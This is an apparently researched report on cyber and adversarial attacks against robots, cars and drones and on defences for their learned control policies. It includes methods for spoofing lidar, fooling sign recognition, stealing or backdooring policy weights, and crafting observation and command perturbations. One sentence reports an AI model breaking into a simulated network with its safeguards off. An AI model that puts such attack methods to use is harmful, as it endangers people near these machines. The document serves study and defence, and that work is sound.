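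Nine months later, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) described three more flaws, all high-severity, in version 5.5.0 of the control app. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it, manage its GPS and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses), and operate its emergency stop. Someone with a modified app could join a session without the operator noticing. An attacker on the network could also disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control, removing what is often the last safeguard when a robot misbehaves.

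An attacker must get onto the robot's Wi-Fi before using the 2026 flaws. That may not be hard, since an earlier version of the app contained Wi-Fi credentials, according to the 2025 advisory. Neither advisory listed a fix when INCIBE published it. INCIBE marked all six flaws as not exploited.

### How common are such flaws?

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a public database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software they use. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports its first figures, which run to 16 November:

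| Records that concern robots specifically | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 255 | 100% |
| Open to attack over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 | 65.5% |
| Confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 | 49.8% |
| Could have serious effects on physical safety, in the group's judgement | 81 | 31.8% |

Of the 255 recorded flaws, 167 can be exploited without a login and 128 have no confirmed fix. The published totals don't show how many flaws are in both groups, but at least 40 must be, because 167 and 128 add up to 40 more than 255.

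These figures count published flaws, so a flaw in a laboratory prototype counts as much as one in a product that sold a million units, and a robot that nobody has examined does not appear. Some flaws without a confirmed fix may have been fixed. Unitree's September firmware, for example, may well work, although Laflamme had not verified it. In AI software, 90% of flaws had a confirmed fix, so robot makers seem slower to fix flaws or worse at documenting the fixes.

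The group's profile on CTFtime, a website about hacking contests, names its organisers as researchers from VicOne, which specialises in vehicle and robot security. VicOne has staged demonstrations such as one in which a printed flyer made a robot dog raise its fists, as reported in iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*. The company's commercial interest in showing that robots are vulnerable is a reason to treat the safety judgements with some caution, though the simple counts need less.

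The security company IOActive (2026) examined three consumer robots and found that none had the basic protections it had recommended in 2017, such as encryption and a check on who is sending commands. One was an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears. It accepted motor commands without a login from up to 70 metres away, which gives an attacker direct control of motors attached to somebody's body. Another was a window-cleaning robot, and an attacker could switch off its suction motors while it was working. Three robots are too few to represent the market.

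A flaw in a cloud service can affect far more machines than one that requires an attacker to be nearby. A researcher known as tokay0 found that an attacker could use the digital certificate from one Shark robot vacuum to send commands to others in the same region of Amazon's cloud. Over 24 hours in one region, tokay0 saw responses associated with the command feature from about 674,000 serial numbers. The researcher took control of only one other vacuum, which they also owned. Shark's maker fixed the flaw in July 2026 by changing its cloud service, so owners did not have to install anything.

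### From a break-in to the learned controller

The disclosures concern access to robots, and none includes an attack on a policy trained by reinforcement learning. What an intruder could do to such a policy is partly a matter of inference:

| Part of the control loop | What researchers reported | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Outsiders can steer the Vision 60 and operate the exoskeleton's motors | An intruder with root access to the G1 could bypass its walking policy and command the joints |
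| Observations | Outsiders can manage the Vision 60's GPS and lidar | An intruder could replace sensor readings with ones computed to mislead a policy |
| Weights | Attackers can gain root access to the G1's movement computer | An intruder could copy, edit or replace a policy stored there |

Laflamme listed several things an intruder could do to a G1, including replacing its onboard AI models, tampering with its perception and movement software, and disabling collision detection. The list, which Paganini quotes, describes possibilities rather than experiments. These attacks are plausible because root access normally lets a user change any file on a computer, but a check on a separate chip could prevent some of them.

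It is also unclear whether the robots in these disclosures were running learned policies. Unitree publishes code for training G1 walking policies by reinforcement learning, so such policies do exist for the G1. INCIBE's advisories do not describe how the Vision 60's walking controller works.

An intruder who steers the Vision 60 through its normal controls doesn't need to fool the controller, because the robot balances and steps over obstacles as usual while it walks where the intruder sends it. A more robust policy would not prevent this, and might even make the robot more useful to the intruder. This is a real product to which the earlier objection applies, that access often makes an attack on the neural network redundant.

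An attacker who can only steer a robot might not be able to topple it, since false commands toppled ANYmal only when combined with another disturbance, such as a false tilt reading. An intruder with root access could probably falsify both the commands and the tilt reading from inside the robot. An attacker sending commands over Wi-Fi would have more trouble with delays and might not be able to change the tilt reading.

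Copying the weights could be the most lasting consequence. If a manufacturer installs the same policy on every robot of a model, an attacker who copies it from one robot has the policy that all of them run. The attacker can use a simulator to look for a pattern or movement that makes the policy fail, then use it on robots whose network flaws the manufacturer has since fixed. They can get the copy by buying a robot and exploiting a flaw like the first G1 flaw, without breaking into anyone else's. White-box attacks may therefore be more realistic for robots on general sale than the academic surveys assume.

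Editing the weights would be harder to notice than stealing the robot. An intruder might plant a backdoor this way, as Vyas and colleagues did in Atari policies. It would survive a fix to the networking software unless the update also replaced the weights. Ordinary software can also hold a backdoor with a trigger. In the Go2, Laflamme made malicious code run whenever somebody pressed a particular button on the handheld controller.

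### Tests on commercial cars

Researchers have also attacked cars without breaking into their computers. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab used small stickers on the road to make a Tesla follow a lane that did not exist. In 2020, researchers at McAfee put a strip of black tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign. The camera in a 2016 Tesla read it as 85, and the car began to accelerate towards that speed. A newer version of the camera did not make the same mistake.

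*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Ningfei Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested published attacks on the sign recognition in several commercial cars. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular car, but they often failed on other systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier academic work had suggested.

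Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to *spatial memorisation*. Once the car has recognised a sign, it remembers the sign until it has passed that location, even if the camera loses sight of it. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign must therefore fool the camera during the whole approach. Suppose a sticker hides the sign in 95% of frames, the car sees 60 frames, and the errors are independent. The chance that the car never recognises the sign is

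0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05.

An attack that succeeds on 95% of single images would then work on about one approach in twenty. The true figure would probably be higher, because consecutive frames look alike and their errors are not independent. Memory can also help an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, since one false recognition may be enough. Requiring several matching frames before the car accepts a sign reduces that risk, but also slows its response to real signs.

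Lidar attacks have become more practical. An attacker can fire laser pulses at the sensor to create false points or drown out the reflections from a real object. Most early experiments used stationary sensors at short range. Takami Sato and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance* (2025), built a device that finds a moving car's lidar and keeps the laser on it. It worked from up to 110 metres away. Against a car travelling at 60 km/h, it made an object disappear from the lidar data in at least 96% of attempts, until the car was 20 metres away. A car at that speed needs about 20 metres to stop once the brakes are fully on, which leaves no time to react.

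Some newer lidars mark their own pulses to distinguish them from others, a safeguard known as *pulse fingerprinting*. Sato and colleagues designed their attack to overcome it, but they needed to know the timing of the lidar's scan, so randomising that timing should make the attack harder. A camera or radar that still detects the object could also prevent a crash, so the crash rate could be lower than the attack's 96% success rate against the lidar.

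All these tests targeted perception, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning. If perception misread a speed limit or missed a pedestrian, such a policy would receive a false observation, and it might respond better or worse than a conventional planner. The tests took place before Momenta's R7 entered production cars, so they provide no direct evidence about it.

### Real attacks and missing records

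People have interfered with robots and driverless cars in service using methods that require no knowledge of neural networks. In May 2024, strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities and shouted racist abuse through the speakers, as ABC News in Australia reported later that year. Ecovacs blamed stolen passwords. In San Francisco in 2023, activists stopped driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. They exploited the driving software's response to an unexpected object, but it is unclear whether a learned policy or a hand-written rule made the cars stop.

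None of the product disclosures described here includes a malicious attack that exploited a learned policy in service. This is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, partly because victims may have reasons to keep quiet. An army, for example, would be unlikely to announce that someone had hijacked its robot dog. The accuracy of INCIBE's "not exploited" label also depends on someone noticing and reporting any attack.

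The cause of a swerve would be hard to establish even in a thorough investigation, since a car misled by an adversarial pattern behaves much like one whose network made an ordinary mistake. Investigators would need the camera images, the exact software version and a reason to suspect a poster beside the road. An intruder with root access could also delete the records.

There have also been few chances for an attack. Suppose 10,000 cars drive with a learned policy for three months, a total of 2,500 car-years, and nobody reports an attack. If people notice and report every attack, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one per 830 car-years. If they notice and report only one in ten, the limit rises to about one per 83 car-years, or up to about 12,000 attacks a year in a fleet of a million cars.

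The past may be a poor guide for another reason. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network at a median cost of $168, with the model's safeguards off and nobody defending the network.

### What makers must test and report

Vehicle makers already have security obligations. UN Regulation 155, which has covered all new cars in the European Union since July 2024, requires a manufacturer to assess the risks of cyberattacks, test its protections before approval and monitor its vehicles for attacks. The manufacturer must report the results to the approval authority at least once a year. China's standard GB 44495-2024 has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026 and covers external connections, communications, software updates and data. Neither rule requires a test in which a learned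 adversary attacks the driving policy. In the United States, makers must report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance, but this requirement does not cover attacks that cause no crash.

Robots come under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires makers of connected products to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw. This duty took effect in September 2026, while most of the act's design requirements apply from December 2027. The act exempts products developed exclusively for defence and cars already covered by the vehicle rules.

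The reports under Regulation 155 and the Cyber Resilience Act go to authorities, not directly to the public. They could eventually give regulators a better record of attacks than outside researchers have, but only if manufacturers can distinguish an attack on a policy from an ordinary failure.

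## Trials of defences

The rules on vehicle and robot security don't cover how to make a policy harder to fool. Researchers have proposed many defences, and a new one usually works against the attack it was designed to stop. It may still fail against later attacks, as the ring attacks on the retrained KataGo showed. A fair trial therefore needs an *adaptive attack*, one designed or retrained against the defended system. Few defences have faced such an attack outside a simulator, and ANYmal's retraining is the clearest example of one that has.

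### Training against an adversary

In 2017, Lerrel Pinto and three colleagues turned training into a game between a controller and an adversary that learned to push and pull the simulated robot's body. The adversary's reward was the negative of the controller's. Training alternates between the two:

1. Freeze the adversary and train the controller to cope with it.
2. Freeze the controller and train the adversary to make it fail.
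3. Repeat.

The goal is a controller that does well against the worst adversary, or

max over π of min over ν of E[G₀ | π, ν],

where ν is the adversary's policy. A well-chosen push can imitate a wrong mass or friction in the simulator, so the method serves the same purpose as domain randomisation, except that an opponent picks the difficult conditions.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues adapted the idea to false sensor readings with a method called ATLA, which trains the agent against their learned adversary. A later variant, PA-ATLA, simplifies the adversary's task. The adversary chooses a target action for the agent, and a gradient calculation finds the false reading that best produces that action. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the adversary then chooses three numbers per step instead of eleven.

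Training two agents takes longer than training one. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports training times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Ordinary training took 1.2 hours, ATLA 2.5 and PA-ATLA 4.6. The finished policy is an ordinary network, so it adds no delay when the robot runs.

The controller mainly learns to handle the kinds of attack it meets in training. In the same tests, an ATLA-trained Hopper controller earned a return of 3,261 without an attack, 1,452 under the kind of attack it had trained against, and 869 under another kind. On HalfCheetah, even the kind of attack used in training cut the return from 5,401 to 343. Every method had two million training steps, which may be too few for a method that trains two agents.

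### Penalties for inconsistent actions

A developer can also leave out the adversary and penalise the policy for acting differently on similar readings. Zhang and colleagues derived such a penalty from their bound on the damage that false readings can do. Training then minimises

ordinary loss + λ · E over s of [max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))],

where D measures how much the action probabilities differ and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If λ is very large, the safest course for the policy is to ignore its sensors, because a policy that never reacts to anything pays no penalty.

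Trying every false reading ŝ is impossible, so programs calculate a range that must contain the network's output. If a neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂ and the attacker can shift each reading by up to 0.1, the neuron's output can change by at most 0.3. Passing such ranges from layer to layer gives a guaranteed range for the final command. This range is usually wider than necessary because the worst cases for different neurons may not occur together, so the penalty is conservative.

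Two other methods use these ranges differently. RADIAL trains the policy as if an attacker had made its good actions as unlikely as possible and its bad ones as likely as possible. WocaR-RL trains an extra network to estimate the return under attack, and favours actions that remain good in the worst case. All three assume the attacker stays within a budget ε that the developer fixed before training.

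According to *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), the original bound contained a mistake, and its constant α should be 2 max |R| / (1 − γ)². For the vehicle with the hidden obstacles, this raises α from 182 to 200, which makes a loose bound slightly looser. The penalty works the same way with either constant.

### What robustness costs

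In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (December 2025), Li, Lv and colleagues compared several of these defences on four simulated robots. They trained 17 policies with each of the main methods and reported the median result. They used six attacks, including random noise and three that had to learn from the policy before they could attack it. The table shows the return without an attack, then the return under the worst of the six.

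| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,081 → 79 | 4,662 → 336 | 5,048 → −213 | 5,381 → −3,107 |
| Only against the worst adversary | 2,101 → 1,001 | 2,095 → 1,270 | 1,412 → 1,079 | 1,709 → 1,648 |
| Penalty for inconsistent actions | 3,518 → 1,286 | 4,875 → 997 | 4,780 → 1,443 | 5,367 → 2,355 |
| BARPO, the paper's own method | 3,684 → 1,340 | 4,732 → 2,699 | 4,837 → 3,181 | 5,024 → 2,825 |

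Random noise reduced the unprotected Hopper's return only to 2,923, while an attack reduced it to 79. The best defended Hoppers kept about 1,300 of roughly 3,600 points.

Even that may overstate how well they perform. Hopper earns a point for every step it stays upright, and a run lasts up to 1,000 steps, so a robot that stands still scores about 1,000. A return of 1,300 could come from a robot that barely moves, or from one that hops normally and falls a third of the way through. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, although the second would be far worse on real hardware.

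Training only against the worst adversary gave the Ant agent the most consistent scores in the table, 1,709 without an attack and 1,648 with one. But the ordinary Ant agent scores three times as high when it is not attacked, and most machines are rarely under attack.

Li and colleagues argue that this loss comes from how training works, and that robustness and good performance don't conflict in principle. They consider attackers whose false readings never change which action is best. Under that restriction, they say, one policy is the best both with and without an attack, though finding it is difficult.

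Training changes the network's weights in small steps, each meant to raise the return, and stalls where no small step helps. If the return is the height of a landscape and the weights are a position on it, ordinary training tends to climb a high peak where the policy is fragile. Training against the worst adversary uses the return under attack as the height instead. This hardly changes the height where the policy is robust but lowers it sharply where the policy is fragile, which leaves valleys between the hills. A policy that starts on a low, robust hill can't cross them to reach a higher one. In an example with two states and two actions, about a third of starting policies got stuck on a poor solution in this way.

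BARPO therefore trains against a weaker adversary, which tries to change the policy's actions as much as possible, whether or not the change does harm. It also mixes in some ordinary training. This fills in some of the valleys. Even without the ordinary training, using the weaker adversary instead of the worst-case one raised normal returns by 75% to 156%. Returns under attack also rose, though by only 4% on Hopper.

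The explanation fits these results, but the restriction on the attacker excludes the hardest cases, such as the one where the vehicle's attacker can swap "near" and "far".

### Testing with thousands of attackers

How well a learned attack works depends on the settings used to train it, such as how fast the adversary learns. Earlier studies typically tried between 30 and about 200 settings. In September 2026, Andam and colleagues tested each policy against 2,328 learned attackers of three types. They also ran 432 versions of one attack against each of six defences and found that the most damaging 5% of settings overlapped little between defences. A tester who reuses the settings that broke another policy can therefore easily mistake a vulnerable policy for a robust one.

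Averages over attackers can be misleading in the same way. In one comparison of five policies, the one with the best mean and median return scored close to zero against some attackers. Andam and colleagues recommend using the minimum return, or the average return against the most damaging few per cent of attackers.

Their own defence, Advis, estimates the return under attack from runs that the robot completed without an attack. For each recorded action, it divides the probability that the policy would take that action under attack by the normal probability, then multiplies these ratios along the run to get the run's weight. Runs that an attack would make more likely therefore count for more. For example, if a run has two actions with normal probabilities of 0.5 each and probabilities under attack of 0.6 and 0.2, its weight is 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.48. Over hundreds of steps, this product tends to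 shrink towards zero or become very large, so Advis uses short stretches of each run and raises the attack budget gradually.

The other September paper tunes λ automatically. The developer states a tolerable loss under attack, Δ, for example 20% of the normal return. After each batch of runs, the program estimates an upper limit C on the loss and sets

λ ← max(0, λ + k (C − Δ)),

where k is a small step size. The penalty grows while the policy looks too fragile and shrinks once it looks robust enough. The paper applies this to the plain penalty (RaC-SA) and to RADIAL (RaC-Radial).

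| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA | 3,261 → 869 | 5,401 → 343 | 6,132 → 222 |
| Penalty with fixed λ | 3,555 → 1,129 | 4,903 → 3,796 | 6,129 → 401 |
| RaC-SA | 2,276 → 1,074 | 4,983 → 4,802 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,903 → 3,728 | 5,585 → 4,644 |
| Advis | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,781 → 4,111 | 4,627 → 2,155 |

HalfCheetah with RaC-SA lost only 4% of its return under the worst of 2,328 attackers, whereas the smallest loss for that robot in the December table was 24%. Hopper improved less. Its best return under attack was 1,569, and the policy that achieved it gave up about a quarter of the normal return that the fixed penalty allowed. (The two groups used different code, so small differences between their tables mean little.)

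Training with a tolerance Δ doesn't guarantee that a policy's loss will stay within it. RaC-Radial's Hopper policy was trained with a tolerance of 20% but lost 43%. Andam and colleagues leave out part of the upper limit to keep training stable, and they accept that a policy may then exceed the tolerance. A stricter tolerance didn't always help. RaC-Radial's HalfCheetah policy scored 888 under one type of attack with a tolerance of 10%, compared with 4,680 at 20%.

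The September figures are too favourable for judging safety, for two reasons. First, they are *interquartile means*, which leave out the worst quarter of runs as well as the best. RaC-Radial's reported score on Walker2d under one attack was 4,849, with a standard deviation of about 2,000, so some runs probably ended in early falls. Second, the researchers chose which policy to report by its results against the same attackers that produced its score.

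Robust training with RaC-SA took 2.5 hours of wall-clock time, only about 20 minutes more than training with the fixed penalty. Testing required far more computation, about 1,380 processor-hours for one method on one robot. Few companies would repeat those tests after every software update unless a regulator or customer asked for them.

### Corrupted commands

A policy with steady outputs can still lose control if an attacker alters its commands on the way to the motors. In 2019, Chen Tessler and colleagues trained policies alongside an adversary that does this. The method greatly reduced performance without an attack when Nie, Fu and colleagues repeated it on HalfCheetah in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025). It scored 1,461, compared with 9,745 for ordinary training.

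Their alternative needs no adversary. The program learns the usual estimate of each action's value and a second, pessimistic one,

Q_adv(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[min over |δ| ≤ ε of Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ)],

which is the value of an action if an attacker corrupts every later command in the most harmful way. The policy learns from a roughly equal mixture of the two estimates. When they pull its weights in opposite directions, the program removes from each the part that works against the other.

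In the tests, the attacker can add up to ε to each command at every step. The researchers made the attack adaptive by training a new pessimistic estimate for each policy and using it to choose the corruption. The defence raised Hopper's return under this attack from 1,473 to 2,575 with one learning algorithm, but only from 621 to 914 with another. Normal returns also rose, by 7% and 15%. The defence therefore does not seem to reduce performance in ordinary use, although how much it protects depends heavily on the learning algorithm.

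Testing each policy against one type of attacker is not enough given the September results, particularly when the attack uses the same formula as the defence. The limit on how much the attack can change a command also favours the defender, because an intruder who can write to the motor link has little reason to keep the changes small.

### A driving policy and an adversary that wants a crash

If an adversary earns the negative of a car's reward, it can succeed by making the car slow or uncomfortable, and the car then learns to resist those nuisances. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards the adversary only for collisions, with one point for each. The car must turn left across oncoming traffic in SUMO, a traffic simulator. Its policy observes the car's speed and heading and the six nearest vehicles, then chooses an acceleration. At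 each step, the adversary picks the acceleration it wants, then uses the policy's weights to compute the small change in the observation that comes closest to producing it.

The driving policy trains against this adversary under two constraints:

- On true observations, its actions must have a low collision risk, as judged by the adversary's own value estimate.
- Its actions on true and falsified observations must stay close together.

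The first constraint keeps the policy from driving worse when nobody attacks it, and the second is another version of the penalty for inconsistency. The weight on each constraint rises while the policy violates that constraint.

Without an attack, the policy completed every turn and averaged 12.6 metres a second, compared with 13.1 for the fastest alternative. With the largest attack budget, 0.05, it completed 87% of turns and crashed in the rest. The best earlier defence completed 68%, and ordinary policies completed between 1% and 7%.

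With a smaller attack budget of 0.03, the new policy completed only 75% of its turns, and the earlier defence also did worse than at 0.05. This is odd because an attacker with the larger budget can do everything that one with the smaller budget can, so a perfect attack would never become weaker as the budget grew. If the researchers tested the same policy at both budgets, its true success rate at 0.05 is no higher than about 75%, but they may have trained a separate policy for each budget. It is also unclear whether they trained a fresh adversary against the finished policy, the step that revealed the Go programs' weaknesses. In any case, a crash in one turn out of eight would be unacceptable, and the study covers only one manoeuvre.

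### Drones: ARMOR and ASGARD

*ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is meant to let a drone recognise a sensor attack from its recent history and keep flying. The attacker interferes from outside, for example with false GPS signals or sound that disturbs the gyroscope, and can't touch the motors or the onboard software. Training has two stages.

In the first stage, a "teacher" network receives the drone's state and information that no real drone would have, including which sensor is under attack and how large its error is. The teacher compresses this into a description of 20 numbers plus a measure of uncertainty, and the flying policy learns from that description by reinforcement learning. In the second stage, a "student" network receives only the last 200 sensor-based states and learns to reproduce the teacher's description. The drone flies with the student and the unchanged policy.

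ARMOR completed 87% of missions on average across attacks on five sensors and never crashed. A policy trained with Pinto's method completed 83%, also without a crash, so the gain over plain adversarial training is small when the attacks are familiar. The difference appears with unfamiliar ones:

| Trained on | Tested on | Pinto's method | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Gyroscope | 0% success, 60% crashes | 60% success, no crashes |
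| GPS | Gyroscope and accelerometer | 0% success, 75% crashes | 50% success, 10% crashes |
| Gyroscope | GPS | 5% success, 70% crashes | 70% success, 5% crashes |
| Gyroscope | GPS and accelerometer | 5% success, 80% crashes | 55% success, 8% crashes |

ARMOR also needed about half as many training steps as Pinto's method and performed as well as an ordinary policy under normal conditions. A mission counted as a success if the drone ended within five metres of its goal, which is a loose standard for doorstep delivery.

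Dash and colleagues chose the patterns of false readings in advance. In some, the error grew slowly to avoid notice, but none came from an attacker who had practised against ARMOR. Such an attacker could search for a pattern that the student fails to distinguish from normal flight, much as Franzmeyer and colleagues searched for attacks that detectors miss. If the attacker falsifies every sensor that reveals the drone's position, and the false readings are consistent, the history of readings contains no evidence of the attack for the student to use.

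*ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) addresses the other end of the control loop, where the sensor readings are genuine but an intruder overwrites the policy's commands in memory before the motors receive them. ASGARD uses the same two training stages, with a small network called the monitor between the policy and the motors. At each step, the monitor receives the description of the situation, the possibly corrupted command and a prediction of the drone's next state, and it sends on a corrected command. It learned from a mixture of normal and attacked flights, with the policy's original command always as the correct output.

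When the attacker corrupted one of the four commands (pitch, roll, thrust or overall speed), ASGARD completed 95% of missions without a crash, compared with 50% for ARMOR and 40% for an undefended policy. When the attacker corrupted all four at once, ARMOR and the undefended policy crashed every time, while ASGARD completed 67% of missions and crashed in 10%. ASGARD was less effective against some attacks it had not been trained on. After training only on changes to overall speed, it completed 44% of missions when the attacker altered the pitch.

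These attacks also followed preset patterns. ASGARD assumes that the intruder can rewrite commands but not the policy or the monitor, which are stored in read-only memory. The monitor's output still has to travel to the motors, and an intruder who can alter it on the way defeats the defence.

If the policy and its input can both be trusted, the drone could run the policy a second time, just before the command reaches the motors, and use that output. This simpler defence might work as well as ASGARD, and it would not need a network to estimate the original command. The paper compares ASGARD with ARMOR and an undefended policy, but not with this defence.

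Both papers tested their systems only on a single simulated quadcopter and leave real drones for later work. ARMOR excludes attacks on commands and ASGARD excludes attacks on sensors, and nobody has tried the two defences together against an intruder who can attack both.

### Filters and detectors

When retraining a policy is impractical, for example because a company bought it from a supplier, a filter can clean each observation before it reaches the policy. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that averages the outputs of three filters. The first adds random noise to break up the attacker's pattern. The second is an *autoencoder*, a network that has learned to compress and rebuild normal observations. The third uses principal component analysis to keep only the main directions in which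 normal observations vary.

On a simulated motorway, an attack raised the collision rate from 3% to 50%. Each filter alone lowered it to about 25%, and an ensemble that averaged all three lowered it to 9%, but the policy's reward recovered only to 60% of normal. In a merging task, an attack raised the collision rate from 1% to 69%, and the ensemble lowered it to 2%.

However, the attacker computed each perturbation for the policy without the filters. An adaptive attacker would include them in the calculation, which is straightforward because the autoencoder and the third filter are smooth functions and the attacker can average out the effect of the noise over several samples. The first filter also adds to the attacker's change without removing it, so about a third of the change reaches the policy whatever the other two filters do. Mohan and colleagues tested the filters only under attack,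 so the filters' effect on normal driving is unknown.

A detector raises an alarm when it suspects tampering, but does not change the observation. In 2017, Yen-Chen Lin and colleagues proposed predicting the next camera frame from earlier ones, then comparing how the policy would act on the predicted and actual frames. A large difference between the actions suggests tampering. Mohan and colleagues note that this kind of method has reached 100% accuracy on some benchmarks. But an attacker may also have altered the earlier frames on which the prediction depends. Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained attacks to look normal, and these got past their detector nearly every time.

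False alarms are the main drawback of attack detectors. If a car makes ten decisions a second and its detector wrongly flags one in 10,000, it will have a false alarm about every 17 minutes. Requiring several detections in a row before raising an alarm makes false alarms rarer but gives an attack more time to work. The car also needs a safe response to an alarm. If it responds by stopping, anyone who can set off the detector can stop the car.

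### Safety layers that override the policy

A conventional safety layer checks each command and replaces it if it would lead to danger. A *shield* does this with a list or model of forbidden actions. A *control barrier function* uses a number h that is positive while the machine is safe and zero at the edge of danger, and allows only commands for which

h(next state) ≥ (1 − κ) · h(present state),

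with κ between 0 and 1. Let h be a drone's distance from a wall and κ = 0.1. At ten metres the drone may move at most one metre closer in the next step, then 90 centimetres, and so on, so it never reaches the wall.

Dash and colleagues point out that such a layer fails if an attacker falsifies the position it relies on. The delivery robot's kerb check has the same weakness. If false GPS signals make a drone that is five metres from the wall appear to be ten metres away, the layer can let it hit the wall on the seventh step while calculating that about five metres remain. A designer can add a margin for error, but the GPS attacks that Dash and colleagues simulated shifted the position by up to 20 metres, and a margin that large would make a drone useless in a street.

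Handing part of the flight to a conventional controller didn't solve this either. Dash and colleagues tested a hybrid in which a learned policy flies in unsafe zones and a PID controller flies elsewhere. It completed 42% of missions and crashed in 41% under the same five kinds of attack. Building safety into the policy did no better in Fan and colleagues' left-turn experiment. Two policies trained with standard safety methods completed every turn when there was no attack, but at most 7% under attacks with the largest budget.

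An override is much more useful when it has a source of information that the attacker can't reach. The GPS rule in CARLA blocked steering attacks through the camera for this reason, and a separate distance sensor could stop the drone at the wall even if the GPS reading was false. Such an override would also catch many of the forged commands that ASGARD tries to repair, provided it sits after the point where the intruder writes them. It has to be simple enough to finish within the control interval and cautious enough to prevent a crash, so it will sometimes brake unnecessarily, for example for a plastic bag, when a driver behind may not expect the car to stop.
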